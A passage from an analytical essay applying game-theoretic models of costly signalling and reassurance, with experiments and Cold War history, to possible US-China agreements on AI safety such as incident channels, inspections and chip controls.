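The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes rose, but exploiter types tended to stop at lower stakes. Assurance types made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the stakes were 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when they were 2. Players recognised this, and their trust rose more after a cooperative move at higher stakes. Pairs of assurance types were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

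But pairs of assurance types cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two assurance types will always cooperate in the second round. At the best stakes, with all levels of trust combined, they did so just over 40 per cent of the time. The highest rate for any combination was 54 per cent, when initial trust was two thirds and both rounds had equal stakes. When initial trust was one third, pairs of assurance types failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

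Some of this caution was a mistake. Assurance types defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time when they should have cooperated, given how the other players actually behaved. With trust of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, the expected payoff was $0.91 from opening with cooperation and $0.65 from opening with defection. The players who defected in such cases were also worse judges of others. After seeing a cooperative move, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed types correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to uncertainty.

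Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, which have more experience and far more to lose. The players also could not talk to each other. But they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does, and still often missed a chance to cooperate.

In a 1987 experiment, Plous put some subjects in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but misjudge each other. Each subject faced one of two strategies. Status Quo matched what the subject did, while Disarmament Initiatives began with unconditional cooperation and then started matching.

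In both games, matching alone sustained the competition and the hostile attitudes and emotions that went with it. Unilateral initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. A rival's response to an initiative can therefore help show which game it is playing. Matching the rival's behaviour reveals little, because a rival of either type may keep defecting against a state that defects.

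A rival's response to an initiative is only a clue to what it prefers. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing has a 0.5 probability of being an assurance type, and that an assurance type would reciprocate an initiative with probability 0.6 and an exploiter type with probability 0.3. If Beijing reciprocated, the probability that it is an assurance type would rise to 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. If it didn't respond, the probability would fall to 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. An exploiter type might also reciprocate the first few initiatives in the hope of receiving a bigger one.

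### Would an exploiter find this too expensive?

Most of the AI measures that the two governments have agreed to or that others have proposed have one version that requires a state to give up little and another that requires it to give up a lot. An exploiter type could accept the first version.

| Act | Cheap version | Expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Opening it | Reporting a failure that nobody abroad would have noticed |
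| Shared testing methods | Describing standard tests | Sharing full results for the strongest model |
| Domestic safety law | Rules for public products | Rules that also bind military and internal models |
| Published incident reports | A selection of minor failures | Every serious failure, with outside checks |
| Access for inspectors | Visits to declared sites | Visits to suspected sites at short notice |
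| Eased chip controls | A few older chips | Enough advanced chips to narrow the gap |

Almost all the agreements so far are ones a state could make whatever it really prefers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence at Shenzhen without going into a definition. A state that intended to exploit its rival's restraint could accept guardrails for something neither side had defined.

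The incident channel could reveal more once a government uses it. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident with one of its own models. A warning about an attack that the Americans would soon notice anyway would reveal little about Beijing's type. Beijing would reveal more by reporting the failure of a secret military model that had harmed nobody outside China, because an exploiter type would most want to hide that programme. But many assurance types would keep quiet too, so silence would be very weak evidence of Beijing's type.

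An exploiter type loses little by sharing test methods and may even benefit, because it also wants its secret models to work safely. Full test results are more revealing because they would show how capable a government's best models were, which an exploiter type planning a surprise would want to conceal. But they could also show a rival how to misuse a model or where its defences were weak, so an assurance type might share only a summary.

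#### Laws and incident reports

A safety law has some of the advantages of Gorbachev's domestic reforms, because a country benefits from fewer accidents at home whatever its rival does. But a law that slows a country's own developers is more dangerous if the rival races ahead, so its payoff depends much more on the rival's actions than the payoff from releasing Sakharov did. A duty to report accidents would therefore be safer to adopt alone than a cap on training runs.

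Domestic laws also tend to restrain companies more than they restrain the government, whose preferences a rival wants to know. An exploiter-type government could regulate its companies strictly while its armed forces trained whatever models they liked. A law would be more convincing if it covered the government's own models and someone outside the government could enforce it. American courts could do this to some extent, though secrecy would limit what they heard. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so the same law would be weaker evidence of Beijing's preferences. The proposals before Congress are also limited evidence, because a bill that never passes doesn't restrain the government.

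A government or company can easily leave failures out of its published incident reports. One that reported ten small failures and hid a large one could look more open than one that reported nothing. The reports become harder to fake if the law requires them, protects employees who reveal omissions, and lets victims publish their own accounts. Even complete reports might be better evidence of a company's honesty than of whether its government would break a pledge.

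#### Inspectors and chips

Short-notice inspections are probably the hardest measure to accept for a state that is already cheating or plans to cheat soon. They are also hard to accept for an honest state with secrets. During the INF negotiations, Washington demanded the right to inspect any suspected site. When Moscow became willing to accept intrusive inspections, Washington backed away from its demand, partly because American agencies and arms manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

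A government should therefore learn more from consent than from refusal. Suppose an assurance type would let inspectors into suspected AI sites with probability 0.4 and an exploiter type with probability 0.1. If Washington initially saw a 0.5 probability that Beijing was the assurance type, consent would raise that probability to 0.8, while refusal would lower it only to 0.4.

Large chip sales to China would be a strong signal from Washington if they gave up a lead that an exploiter type would want to keep. But they run into the upper limit in Kydd's model, because an assurance type that was unsure of Beijing would also hesitate to sell chips it could not get back. Renting out computing power in overseas data centres is less risky because Washington could cut off access, but for the same reason an exploiter type would give up less by making the offer. Beijing might also see chip sales as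 an attempt at control rather than a sacrifice.

The same act can be a bigger sacrifice for one government than for the other. A cap on training just below the level of the largest American data centres would constrain Washington more than Beijing for now, so American compliance would be better evidence of preferences than Chinese compliance. The two governments might learn more from different steps that require similar sacrifices. For example, Washington could allow a fixed amount of rented computing power for a year, while Beijing let foreign inspectors check how one large data centre was using its chips.

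### Signals and enforcement

Inspections and penalties can make a pledge work without revealing what either side prefers. A signal gives the rival evidence about a state's existing payoffs, whereas inspections and penalties change those payoffs by lowering what the state can expect from cheating while its rival complies (T). An exploiter type may then keep the pledge, but would still cheat if the inspectors left.

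Better enforcement makes it harder to tell why a state complies, just as the threat of sanctions made it hard to tell why Chinese commercial hacking fell. Without inspectors, compliance would reveal more about a state's preferences if its rival could observe it, but the rival usually could not. Governments that want to learn about each other's preferences could leave some low-stakes promises without penalties and strictly enforce those where cheating would be dangerous.

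A state can signal its preferences by agreeing to enforcement, even though its later compliance is not a signal. An exploiter type that accepts thorough inspections gives up its chance to cheat, while an assurance type gives up only some secrecy. The promise is less reassuring if a government can expel the inspectors whenever it likes. Requiring a year's notice before leaving would help, because the rival would have time to respond.

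### When a sincere signal fails

A government can send a costly signal and still fail to convince its rival. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations, the new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested on television that Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. The CIA's senior analyst of the Soviet Union later recalled that until the autumn of 1988, sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to its old system.

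Other Americans thought the concessions were sincere but forced by Reagan's military build-up. Anyone who sees a concession as weakness may recommend more pressure instead of a concession in return. Reassurance would then have left an assurance type in Moscow worse off.

A rival can read an offer to limit AI development as a trick or as a sign of weakness. If Beijing accepted a limit on training, Americans could say it was buying time until it had better chips, or that export controls had left it no choice. If Washington offered to pause, Chinese analysts could suspect a plan to preserve the American lead. They might also conclude that American laboratories had lost control of their models and that Beijing could demand more.

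Better-timed concessions would ease some of these doubts. A limit that Beijing accepted after catching up in chips would be more convincing than one it accepted now, and an American pause would be more convincing if it stopped a model that was nearly ready. Each government could also say in advance what it was giving up and what response it hoped for, so its rival would not have to guess.

Gorbachev also persisted when the first response was disappointing. A government that withdrew its offer after one rebuff would appear to confirm that the offer had been a trick. But persistence is dangerous against an exploiter type, which can accept each concession and give nothing back. A government could protect itself by deciding beforehand how much it was willing to lose in total and dividing that among several concessions. Each concession would still have to be large enough that an exploiter type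 would not make it, and when trust is very low, the government may be able to make only one within its limit.
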